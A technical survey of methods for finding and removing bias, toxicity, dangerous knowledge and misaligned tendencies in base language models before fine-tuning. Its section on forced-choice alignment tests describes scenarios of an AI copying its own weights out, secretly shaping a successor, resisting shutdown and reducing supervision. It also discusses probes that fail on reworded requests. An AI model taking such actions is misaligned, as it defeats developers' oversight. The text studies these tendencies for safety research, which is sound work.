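# Detecting and removing harmful behaviour in a base language model before fine-tuning

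## Base models and the case for fixing them before fine-tuning

A base language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Developers train it further, or fine-tune it, to make chat assistants, classifiers that sort posts or job applications, and agents that carry out tasks with software tools. The original training text includes stereotypes, abuse and technical detail about pathogens, and the model learns some of each before fine-tuning. Researchers have therefore tried to find and remove harmful behaviour in the base model itself. This is difficult because the repair has to survive further training by other people.

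### From raw text to many models

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the effort. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network reads a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁ … x_T, training minimises

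L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

This formula does not distinguish good text from bad, so a slur in the data counts as much as a proof. The result is a general predictor that continues a prompt in the style of its training text. After a question, it may write an answer or four more questions, as in a list of exam exercises.

Many developers now add a second, shorter stage called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually one that mixes more specialised data (code, mathematics, text laid out as instructions) into the general data. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, also falls quickly to almost zero during this stage. Developers use midtraining to strengthen mathematics,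 coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents, according to Tu, Zhang and colleagues in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025).

The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of one such pipeline. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. For the larger of their two models, base training took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors, including about a day and a half of midtraining. All post-training took about nine days. They also deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in the midtraining mix. A modern base model may therefore have already seen a good deal of assistant-like text, and the line between a base model and one trained to be an assistant is less sharp than the names suggest.

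Post-training takes three main forms:

- Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but applies it to examples of the wanted behaviour, such as conversations with good replies. To make a classifier, developers usually attach a new output layer and train on labelled examples.
- Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to do this.
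- In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Any of these can update all the weights, or only a small addition to them. A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds a learned correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices, so the network computes with W + BA. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 holds 131,072, less than one per cent as many. Having so few numbers to train is part of the reason so many people can adapt a model they could never have trained.

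Ettinger and colleagues used one base model to make a "Think" model that reasons at length, an "Instruct" model that answers directly, and a set of models that went straight to reinforcement learning. Other developers also build on released models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced lineages among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, though not all of these involved further training. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 were quantised copies, which store the same weights at lower precision. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2026, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Alibaba's own figure, reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026), is above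 300,000, but the lower count is large enough for the argument here.

### Activations, layers and directions

Some methods for finding and removing harmful behaviour work on a model's text, and others work on the numbers inside it. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the vector with information from earlier tokens and outputs an updated vector, called an activation and written h. The last layer's activation determines the probabilities for the next token.

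A direction is a vector v of the same length as h. The dot product h·v, the sum of the products of their matching entries, measures how far the activation points along v. For some concepts researchers can find a v for which this number is high when the text involves the concept and low when it does not. A simple recipe is to average the activations over many harmful texts, average them over many harmless ones, and subtract. Another is to train a probe, usually of the form

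p = σ(w·h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and p is the estimated probability that the text is harmful. The learned vector w is then itself a direction.

Directions can also be used to try to remove a concept. If the direction v has length 1, replacing an activation h with h − (h·v)v removes its component along v, so a probe that relies on v alone can no longer detect the concept. This does not guarantee that the concept is gone. Other directions may carry the same information, and the probe may have found a feature that the network computes but hardly uses when generating text.

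Training can also change activations. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used one such method, circuit breaking, as a baseline for their own. They trained low-rank adapters at six layers of a model to keep activations on benign text unchanged and to make those on harmful text orthogonal to the originals, with a dot product of zero.

### Four kinds of harm

"Harmful behaviour" covers several problems that have little in common except their source in the training data.

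Biased associations tie a social group to a trait, a job or a judgement. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of hate-speech classifiers that more often wrongly flag sentences mentioning certain groups, so that "I am a Muslim" may be classed as hateful. A single output seldom proves such a bias, so one has to compare how the model treats different groups. The harm often appears only once somebody uses the model to make decisions.

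Toxic text (insults, threats, slurs) is easier to detect, since a reader or a classifier can score one passage by itself. But classifiers for offensive language produce more false positives on African American Vernacular English, one of the biases that Jin and colleagues studied, so using them to remove toxicity can introduce bias.

Dangerous knowledge may come in polite and accurate prose, since the harm lies in how a reader could use it. O'Brien and colleagues used a stand-in for such knowledge, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as the genetic engineering of viruses. Experts designed the questions to test knowledge that is close to what a bioweapon maker would need but is not hazardous in itself.

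The last kind is a tendency to act as a misaligned AI that deceives its developers, resists shutdown or gathers power. A base model has no settled character. If the prompt introduces an AI assistant, the model predicts what such an assistant would do, and its training data contains a great deal about AI, from science fiction to technical papers on scheming systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) define the alignment prior as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt casts it as a particular persona. In one of their test questions, an AI designing its own successor must choose whether to make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values.

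### What a model knows and what it tends to do

Dangerous knowledge concerns what the model can do if asked, whereas stereotyping, abuse and misaligned conduct are things it is inclined to do. This difference matters for any remedy. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) classes such inclinations as propensities, in contrast to capabilities.

They express the difference mathematically. For a capability of strength θ and a task of difficulty b, a standard model from educational testing puts the chance of success at σ(a(θ − b)), where a sets how steep the curve is. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

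P ∝ σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)).

The chance of success is now high only while θ lies between a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u. How strong a tendency can be before it causes failure depends on the task. Suppose a system prefers red objects and must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot holds $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, the system can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly.

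Someone repairing a base model can simply try to reduce its knowledge of how to make a pathogen more transmissible, though this also somewhat weakens its knowledge of legitimate biology. With a tendency such as toxicity, they can go too far as well as not far enough. A model that has never met a stereotype or an insult will be a poor moderator, and it may be worse at recognising a request it ought to refuse. Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is because precise facts come from a small share of the documents, which a filter can catch, whereas toxicity or willingness to help with a harmful request needs no precise knowledge.

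A chat model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure has acquired a propensity to refuse, but it may still be capable of explaining it. As Romero-Alvarado and colleagues stress, risk depends on both capability and propensity. Changing either one can therefore help, but a change in propensity protects only for as long as it lasts.

### Why act upstream, and why not

The practical argument for working on the base model is economy. Jin and colleagues presented upstream bias mitigation as a new research direction in 2020, and credit for first posing the question in this form goes to them. Earlier methods reduced bias separately in each application. Every new task then needed its own fairness measure, its own annotations of dialect or gender, sometimes demographic data about users, and a developer with the skill to use them. If one repaired model could pass its repair on, the thousands of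 people who fine-tune it would need none of this. (What Jin and colleagues repaired was an intermediate fine-tuned model and not the raw base, so their experiments test the idea at one remove.)

For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fixing the base model before release is closer to a necessity than a way of saving effort. Downstream users can modify the model however they like, and the original developer cannot recall the copies, so any protection must be in the weights at release.

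Another argument, made by Tice and colleagues, is that pretraining accounts for most of the computation and data, and tendencies that form there may be hard to overwrite. They reject the common view among developers that the base model is neutral and that post-training will supply its values. Post-training may suppress a behaviour without removing the mechanism behind it. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, give a plausible reason: safety post-training uses comparatively little data and often changes the weights only modestly, so later training on something unrelated can wipe out its effect. However, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in agents that use tools, the gains from safety post-training outlasted later training for helpfulness.

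One objection to fixing base models is that harm depends on how a model is used, and a base model has no particular use. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) take this objection furthest in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*. A search for images of a "CEO", for example, could return men and women equally, or in the proportions found among chief executives where the user lives. Both options have defenders, and an application has to pick one. A general-purpose model serves too many populations and purposes for any single standard of fairness to hold across them. Combining fair components can also produce an unfair system. Anthis and colleagues conclude that evaluation should be specific to the context.

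Their argument is strong for bias but weaker for the other harms. Few applications need an assistant that deceives its developers. A vaccine laboratory may want knowledge that the public should not have, but the laboratory's developers could supply it separately. So the objection seems to limit what developers can promise about fairness after an upstream fix, without showing that upstream work in general is futile.

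The other objection, an empirical one, is that fine-tuning changes the weights and may undo a good change as easily as a bad one. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the belief that social biases pass from pretraining into the finished application in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They warned that reducing bias in the pretrained model may not help after fine-tuning. They found that pretraining still plays a role, but thought careful curation of the fine-tuning data was more promising.

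Fixing problems before fine-tuning can also take a lot of computing time. Correcting a mistake in pretraining data may require another pretraining run, which for a model like Olmo 3 means weeks on a large cluster, although a fix that works during midtraining would need only a small fraction of that. Building safety into pretraining can also make a model less capable. Shang and colleagues trained an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate the safe behaviour of a model of the same size that had been pretrained for safety. Across three tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic, the safety-pretrained model averaged 27.42 per cent and its imitator averaged 48.20 per cent.

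### Three questions for any fix

Which side of this dispute is right depends on the harm and the method. Three questions help decide individual cases.

Harmful behaviour can be difficult to detect in a base model. The model does not reliably follow instructions, so a test written for chatbots may measure its failure to follow them instead of its tendency towards the behaviour. A probe may also detect a concept that never affects the output.

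A lower score on one test is weak evidence that a harmful behaviour has been removed from the base model if a reworded prompt or a few examples bring it back.

Whether a harmful behaviour stays removed in derivatives of the base model depends partly on what the person fine-tuning it wants. Someone who fine-tunes a model to summarise contracts has no wish to restore its stereotypes, so the fix only has to survive training aimed at something else. The extent to which it still reduces harm after that training is its carry-over. Someone who wants to recover dangerous knowledge will train on exactly the text the developer took out. The fix then needs tamper resistance, which is the amount of such training the model withstands before the capability returns.

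## Measuring harm in what a base model writes

A base model continues text, so a tester has to write the opening of a document in which the harmful behaviour would come next if the model has learned it. For a multiple-choice question, the tester lays the prompt out like an exam paper and ends it with "Answer: (", so that a letter is almost the only sensible next token. The tester then compares the model's probabilities for "A" and "B", without generating any more text, and counts the more probable letter as the answer.

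This takes little compute and is exact, but the result depends partly on the prompt. Tice and colleagues found that particular wordings often made their models strongly favour one letter, whatever the options were. A model that always picks "A" would look entirely harmful or entirely harmless, depending on whether the harmful option always came first or second. Averaging over both orders gives such a model a score of 50 per cent, which a reader can at least recognise as the score expected from chance.

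A model may also do badly on an exam because it has seen few of them, even if it knows the subject. O'Brien and colleagues had filtered biology out of a model's training data, and were concerned that the filter might have removed exam-style text as well. They therefore trained both the filtered model and an ordinary one on a further 98,764 multiple-choice documents. Both models' scores on the biology test rose by only about two percentage points, so unfamiliarity with exams could not explain why the filtered model scored lower.

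### Stereotypes in word probabilities

Among the tests for biased associations, pronoun ranking measures how much the mention of an occupation shifts a model towards "she" or "he". Steed and colleagues applied it to 28 occupations, using sentences such as "she is a nurse" and several other career-related templates. For each pronoun they took its probability p with the occupation in place, and a prior probability with the occupation blanked out. The score is

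PRB = log(p_she / prior_she) − log(p_he / prior_he).

Suppose that for "nurse" p_she is 0.02 and its prior is 0.01, while p_he is 0.005 and its prior is 0.02. The word "nurse" has then doubled the probability of "she" and cut that of "he" to a quarter, so the score is log 2 − log 0.25 = log 8, or about 2.08. A score of zero means the occupation changed both probabilities by the same factor, and a negative score means a shift towards "he".

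Without the priors, the score would be log(0.02/0.005) = log 4, about 1.39, which understates the shift because this imaginary model began by favouring "he" two to one. But correcting for the priors also hides that initial preference, so a model could score zero on every occupation and still write "he" twice as often as "she". *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) notes that earlier work on a Dutch model treated this preference as the evidence of bias. In a language with grammatical gender, an association between a pronoun and the name of a job may just be correct grammar.

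Steed and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a model that fills blanks using the words on both sides. Most current base models predict only from left to right, so a test for them has to put the pronoun after the occupation. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) describe one such test in *Bias in Language Models*, which uses short prompts such as "accountant is". The test adds up the probabilities of a list of male words and a list of female words, then rescales the two totals to sum to one. This rescaling can make a tiny difference look large. If the male words total 0.0002 and the female words 0.0001, the model's score is 67 per cent male, even though it would almost never write a word from either list.

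Other association tests measure judgements about people. Steed and colleagues gave RoBERTa sentences that named a group and left the description blank, took the model's 20 most likely words for the blank, and had a second model rate how negative they were. Some of the words just named the group again, and the researchers could remove only the obvious ones. CrowS-Pairs, a public test set, uses pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, such as one calling people in trailer parks alcoholics and another saying the same of people in mansions. The test compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. Delobelle and colleagues warn of data-quality problems in CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a similar collection.

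The choice of template can matter as much as the choice of test. Delobelle and colleagues took nine templates that were supposed to carry no meaning, such as "There is the …" and "The … is there", and used each to score the same random sets of professions for gender bias. Scores from neutral templates should rise and fall together, but the correlations were often very weak, and the correlation between those two templates was slightly negative. This experiment used a score computed from activations for the whole sentence, which proved especially unstable. Delobelle and colleagues prefer scores based on word probabilities, such as pronoun ranking, but their templates also changed which words the model predicted. A score from a single template is therefore poor evidence of bias. Even a stable score may not predict harm in use. Lum and colleagues compared seven instruction-tuned models and found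 that using tests of this kind to choose the least biased one worked no better than chance for realistic writing tasks.

### Toxic continuations

Researchers measure a model's toxicity by scoring text it generates. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard test in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They collected 100,000 English sentences from web pages, with equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. A model then generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and an automatic scorer called Perspective API gave each continuation a toxicity score t between 0 and 1.

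Two figures summarise the results. With N prompts and k continuations of each, writing cᵢⱼ for the j-th continuation of prompt i, expected maximum toxicity is

EMT = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ t(cᵢⱼ),

the average score of the worst continuation. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the k continuations scores 0.5 or more. Both describe bad cases. If 24 continuations score 0.05 and one scores 0.9, the prompt contributes 0.9 to the first figure and counts as toxic in the second, although its mean score is only 0.084. For that reason *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual version of the test, reports the mean as well.

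Both figures also rise with the number of samples, as *Aya Model* (2024) points out. If each continuation has an independent chance q of being toxic, the chance that at least one of k is toxic is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. When q is 3 per cent, this is 53 per cent for 25 continuations but 26 per cent for the ten that *PolygloToxicityPrompts* uses, so a "toxicity probability" means little without k.

Gehman and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. The toxicity probability ranged from 0.44 to 0.60 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.82 to 0.90 on toxic prompts. The lower figure came from a model set to write in the style of Wikipedia. Some harmless-looking prompts led every model to produce toxic text. These tended to contain an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of", which on the web is fairly likely to be followed by an insult. More recent models also continue toxic prompts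 with toxic text. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports toxicity probabilities of 0.98 for Gemma 7B and 0.96 for Bloom 7B on such prompts.

High toxicity scores on toxic prompts are only weak evidence of a problem in a base model, because abusive text usually continues with more abuse. Scores on harmless prompts are better evidence that the model tends to produce abuse when nothing in the text calls for it.

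These measurements depend on the scorer, Perspective, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built to help websites moderate comments. It scores a short passage in isolation, without information about who is speaking to whom. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues review 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Like the hate-speech classifiers described earlier, it wrongly flagged harmless mentions of some groups. It also flagged people who were arguing against hatred, and missed hatred that relied on background knowledge instead of rude words. When Gehman and colleagues checked it on small samples, it agreed with their judgements on 88 per cent of human-written documents but only 80 per cent of passages by GPT-2, the kind of text the test scores.

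The score is also easy to misread as the probability that a passage is toxic, which is how Gehman and colleagues treated it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw had calibrated it on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. In such a collection, a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that a comment is toxic. If only one passage in a hundred is toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8 per cent.

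Jigsaw also kept retraining the scorer, often without announcing it, which is worse for anyone comparing a model before and after a fix. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the original prompts about two and a half years later. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, though the text was the same. They also rescored the output of a published detoxification method, and its expected maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent. If its developers had compared new scores for their method with old scores for its rivals, they could have reported an improvement of nearly ten percentage points that came from Jigsaw's retraining.

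Developers have also used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the models trained on the filtered data. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect, the filter removes the dialect, the model stops writing it, and the model's grade improves. Hartmann and colleagues argue that using the same scorer for both tasks rewards its errors instead of exposing them.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active only until December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to score new models on the same scale as old ones. Comparing them will require rescoring the old models' saved text with a different scorer, which is a good reason to follow Pozzobon and colleagues' advice and publish the continuations along with the scores. Researchers can also use human raters. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) made human ratings its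 main measure and reported automatic scores mostly for consistency with earlier work.

### Knowledge tests and lucky guesses

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology questions, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing should score 25 per cent. But always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent, presumably because the question writers took more care over the correct answers and made them longer.

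To measure how much such clues help, O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the options without the questions. The models scored between 50 and 55 per cent. One had a reported knowledge cutoff earlier than the test's publication, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. All three chose the right answer on 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected if they had guessed at random. Removing those 405 left a "robust" set of 868 questions.

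The unfiltered model scored 53 per cent on the full test, but 73 per cent on the guessable questions and 43 per cent on the robust ones. A developer who looked only at the full test could mistake skill at exams for knowledge of biology, and might then judge a fix by whether it had damaged that skill. The robust set probably understates the model's knowledge a little, because it leaves out some questions where only one of the four options is a true statement. A model that recognises that option without seeing the question is using real knowledge.

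O'Brien and colleagues also made a fill-in-the-blank version, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The tester shows the question, appends one candidate answer, and records how probable the model finds it, then repeats this for the other three. For an answer with tokens a₁ … a_T the score is

s(a) = (1/T) Σₜ log p(aₜ | question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁),

and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by T corrects for length. A two-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.1 has a total log probability of −4.6, while a six-token answer at 0.3 per token has −7.2. The raw totals favour the short answer merely for being short. Per token the scores are −2.3 and −1.2, and the longer answer wins.

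Some questions make no sense in this form, because one option is "both A and C" or because the question asks which option is best. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 such questions and kept 1,076. This version is harder because many guesses depend on comparing the options. It can also underestimate what a model knows, since a model may know a fact and still assign low probability to the examiner's phrasing of it. Using both versions is therefore safer than relying on one, and a model whose score falls to chance on both is much more likely to have lost the knowledge than a model whose score does so on only one.

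A low score can also mean that the prompt did not elicit the model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with 16 solved examples before each question, among other attempts to raise the score. A high score shows that a model has absorbed certain facts, but not that it could guide someone through laboratory work, which may require using tools or interpreting images.

### Choosing between two actions

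A tendency to act as a misaligned AI has no ready-made answer key, as factual questions do, so Tice and colleagues wrote one. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 essays, blog posts, podcast transcripts and a textbook on AI safety, and had it turn the dangers discussed there into short scenarios. This produced 4,174 questions, 2,671 from the articles and transcripts and 1,503 from the textbook. Each question offers one aligned and one misaligned action. The misaligned action would help with almost any goal, for example by keeping the system running, getting it more resources or reducing its supervision.

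In one scenario, the AI finds a security flaw that would let it copy its own weights to an outside server, and it can either use the flaw or report it. The prompt states that the reader is an AI, describes the scenario and the two actions, and ends where the letter of the answer should come. Tice and colleagues used four slightly different layouts, each with the options in both orders, for a total of eight formats. A model's misalignment rate is the share of questions on which it picks the misaligned action, averaged over the eight formats. They had also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice material in midtraining so that their models could answer questions in this form.

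To check the answer key, they gave the questions to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from OpenAI. It chose the misaligned action less than 1 per cent of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent of the time when instructed to choose as a misaligned AI would. So the labels are mostly clear, although a few are debatable. In one scenario, a user asks whether hidden instructions are influencing the AI's replies. The AI has been told to keep those instructions secret, but the key labels doing so as misaligned.

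The result also depends heavily on the character in the prompt. In the same check, one set of weights produced nearly opposite scores when the instructions changed. When a base model is given a prompt that says little more than that there is an AI, the test measures the alignment prior. It is therefore well suited to comparing models that differ only in their training data, as Tice and colleagues did.

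Individual scores are harder to interpret, especially in the middle of the range. The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action on 45 per cent of the article-based questions. A model could score 45 per cent because it predicts that AIs will misbehave about half the time, or because it interprets the scenarios so poorly that its choices are close to random. A rate well above or below 50 per cent is more informative, because a model can reach it only by distinguishing misaligned actions from aligned ones.

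A forced-choice test leaves out much of what makes conduct dangerous. The prompt supplies the misaligned plan, so the test cannot show whether the model would devise one itself. It also allows no third option, such as asking a human first. The scenarios do not systematically vary how tempting the misaligned option is, so a rate of 10 per cent could come from a weak tendency that appears only in close calls or from a strong one confined to a few subjects. Choosing a letter is also far easier than deceiving a supervisor over several days. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they measured "propensities rather than execution". Their 6.9-billion-parameter models lacked the skill with tools and long tasks that a more realistic test would need.

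## Detecting harmful concepts inside the model

Testing a model's output reveals harmful behaviour only if the prompt brings it out. Anyone who has the weights can also examine the activations, which may contain a concept that the output does not show. The model computes them anyway, so examining them takes little extra computation. However, the results are hard to interpret, because a detector may respond to something that merely accompanies harm, such as violent vocabulary.

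### Building a probe

The quality of a probe is limited by the quality of its labelled prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests. XSTest was designed to have the same alarming words in both classes, so a safe request about how to kill a Python process is paired with an unsafe one about how to kill a person.

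For each prompt, Tsatsos recorded a base model's activations at one layer and averaged them over the last eight tokens, which come late enough to carry information from the whole request. This gives one vector x of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model. Tsatsos then standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation, so no coordinate dominates just because its values are large.

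The simplest detector is a difference of means, which uses the average harmful vector minus the average harmless one as its direction. Logistic regression instead searches for the weights w and offset b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))),

where yᵢ is +1 for an unsafe prompt and −1 for a safe one. The sum is small when unsafe prompts score high and safe ones score low. The first term penalises large weights, and C sets the balance between the two. The penalty matters because a probe has far more weights than examples. With 4,096 coordinates and 450 prompts, some choice of w will separate the prompts perfectly under almost any labelling, even a random one, so success on the training prompts proves nothing.

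The usual measure of success on new prompts is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC depends only on the ranking, so testers can calculate it without choosing a threshold, although anyone who deploys the probe will need one.

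The test prompts should also differ in kind from the training prompts. Tsatsos sorted XSTest into eight groups, keeping safe prompts together with the unsafe prompts that share their wording. He trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, repeating this until each group had been the test group. He chose the layer by trying a difference of means at every layer on the seven training groups alone, so that the test group didn't influence the choice.

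Finally, a probe should be compared with a classifier that uses only the text. Tsatsos trained the same kind of logistic regression on counts of words or short character sequences. The best of these text classifiers reached an AUC of 0.728, against 0.878 to 0.931 for probes on four base models. The effect of response length should also be checked. In one setting in *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), length alone gave an AUC of 0.995 on a Llama model. Li and colleagues also had to fix some of their data, because item numbers in the prompts correlated with the labels and the same requests appeared in both training and test sets.

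### Meaning or vocabulary

Earlier results looked better than these. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained two weak classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, on activations from five model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After the first few layers, both classifiers distinguished malicious prompts from ordinary ones with over 95 per cent accuracy, and they did about as well on base models as on chat models. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining. However, their malicious prompts came from three public benchmarks and their ordinary ones were written by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so a classifier could have succeeded by recognising topic or style. Accuracy was already close to 80 per cent after a single layer, which also suggests that fairly superficial cues were enough.

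*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest version of this objection. On three base models, its probes were more than 99 per cent accurate on new prompts from the training sources. Accuracy fell to between 33 and 47 per cent on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that the probes had not been trained on. Instruction tuning made little difference. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95 per cent on the training sources, so high scores there did not require information from inside the model.

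The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping the grammar, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. Probes on chat models still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased these requests, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100 per cent of them as harmless, so they had evidently learned the benchmark's phrasing. The chat models themselves classified at least 96 per cent of prompts correctly when asked in words, so they could recognise harm even though the probes relied on an easier cue.

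Some of this failure comes from the training data and the scoring. When phrasing correlates with the label in the training data, any classifier can learn to rely on the phrasing. AdvBench also contains only harmful requests, so an accuracy of 33 per cent means the probe caught a third of them at a threshold fixed on other data. Tsatsos found that such thresholds transfer poorly to other datasets. One that caught 90 per cent of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, a separate public benchmark. A probe can therefore rank prompts fairly well and still miss most of the harmful ones.

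The probes also ranked prompts less accurately on OR-Bench, whose harder section consists of harmless requests that sound harmful. In separating these from toxic prompts, the base-model probes had AUCs of 0.669 to 0.840. They beat the text classifier by 0.03 to 0.20, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81 per cent of the toxic prompts, but also 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless requests that sound harmful. They flagged no more than 3 per cent of ordinary instructions, such as requests for health tips. If the harmless class had contained only ordinary instructions, every probe would have had an AUC of at least 0.944. A developer who tests only on such easy examples may therefore not notice that a probe is detecting alarming language rather than harm.

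Results on chat models are similarly mixed. Li and colleagues trained probes on data from one source and tested them on data from another. The probes had AUCs of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a word-count classifier. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) used a stronger baseline, a classifier built on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate small model computes to summarise a text's meaning. It tested 15 models on 2,248 reworded requests. Linear probes at the end of the request had a median AUC of 0.809, and the comparable embedding classifier had 0.794. The probes had a clear lead, of 0.11, only on requests wrapped in a persuasive argument.

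In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended an instruction to classify the user's message and probed the model's activations at the end of that instruction. This raised their probe's AUC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about four percentage points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". They do not claim that their probe detects true harmfulness.

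There is decent evidence that base models represent something about harm beyond individual words, but a probe's score on familiar prompts greatly exaggerates how well it captures this. Any claim that a probe has found more than is evident from the text should include a comparison with sentence embeddings.

### Refusal before safety training

Some base models refuse harmful requests, which is a separate behaviour from recognising them. Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48 per cent on average when given 100 harmful instructions in a dialogue format, and the chat models made from them refused 90 per cent. A reply counted as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

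A refusal is a plausible next line in such a dialogue. The pretraining data of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 may also include conversations with ChatGPT. LLaMA 1 predates ChatGPT and still refused about half the requests, though its replies were blunter and often said that it did not understand or could not help. A phrase counter classes such replies as refusals, but they are poor evidence of anything like a safety rule.

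Chat models may refuse by the same internal mechanism as base models. Researchers usually look for a refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding such a direction to the base models' activations made them refuse more than 88 per cent of the harmful requests. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, a direction taken from the chat model also made the base model refuse, which suggests that chat training strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

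In OLMo-3 7B, by contrast, the base model had only a weak precursor of the chat model's refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared a refusal direction from the base model with the one in the finished chat model. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.155 (about 81 degrees), where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. This was still higher than for unrelated directions with matching statistics, which stayed below 0.070 in 95 per cent of cases.

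Directions computed from two halves of the data agreed almost perfectly, so poor measurement does not explain the low figure. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the precursor settled into its own final form without moving towards the later chat direction, and the cosine between the two never exceeded 0.155. By contrast, directions for moral content were stable by the end of pretraining and still had a cosine of 0.757 with their earlier form after supervised fine-tuning.

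These results are compatible, because a base model can predict refusals by one mechanism and post-training can build another that produces them more reliably. The studies also used different models, and Reblitz-Richardson compared requests that a model refused with requests it answered, rather than harmful requests with harmless ones. It is safer for an auditor of a base model to assume that a detector of harmful requests is more likely to keep working after post-training than a detector of upcoming refusals.

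### Reusing a base model's probe

Tsatsos tested that first possibility directly by training a probe on each of four base models and applying it, with the same weights and standardisation, to two successors of that base. These were the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

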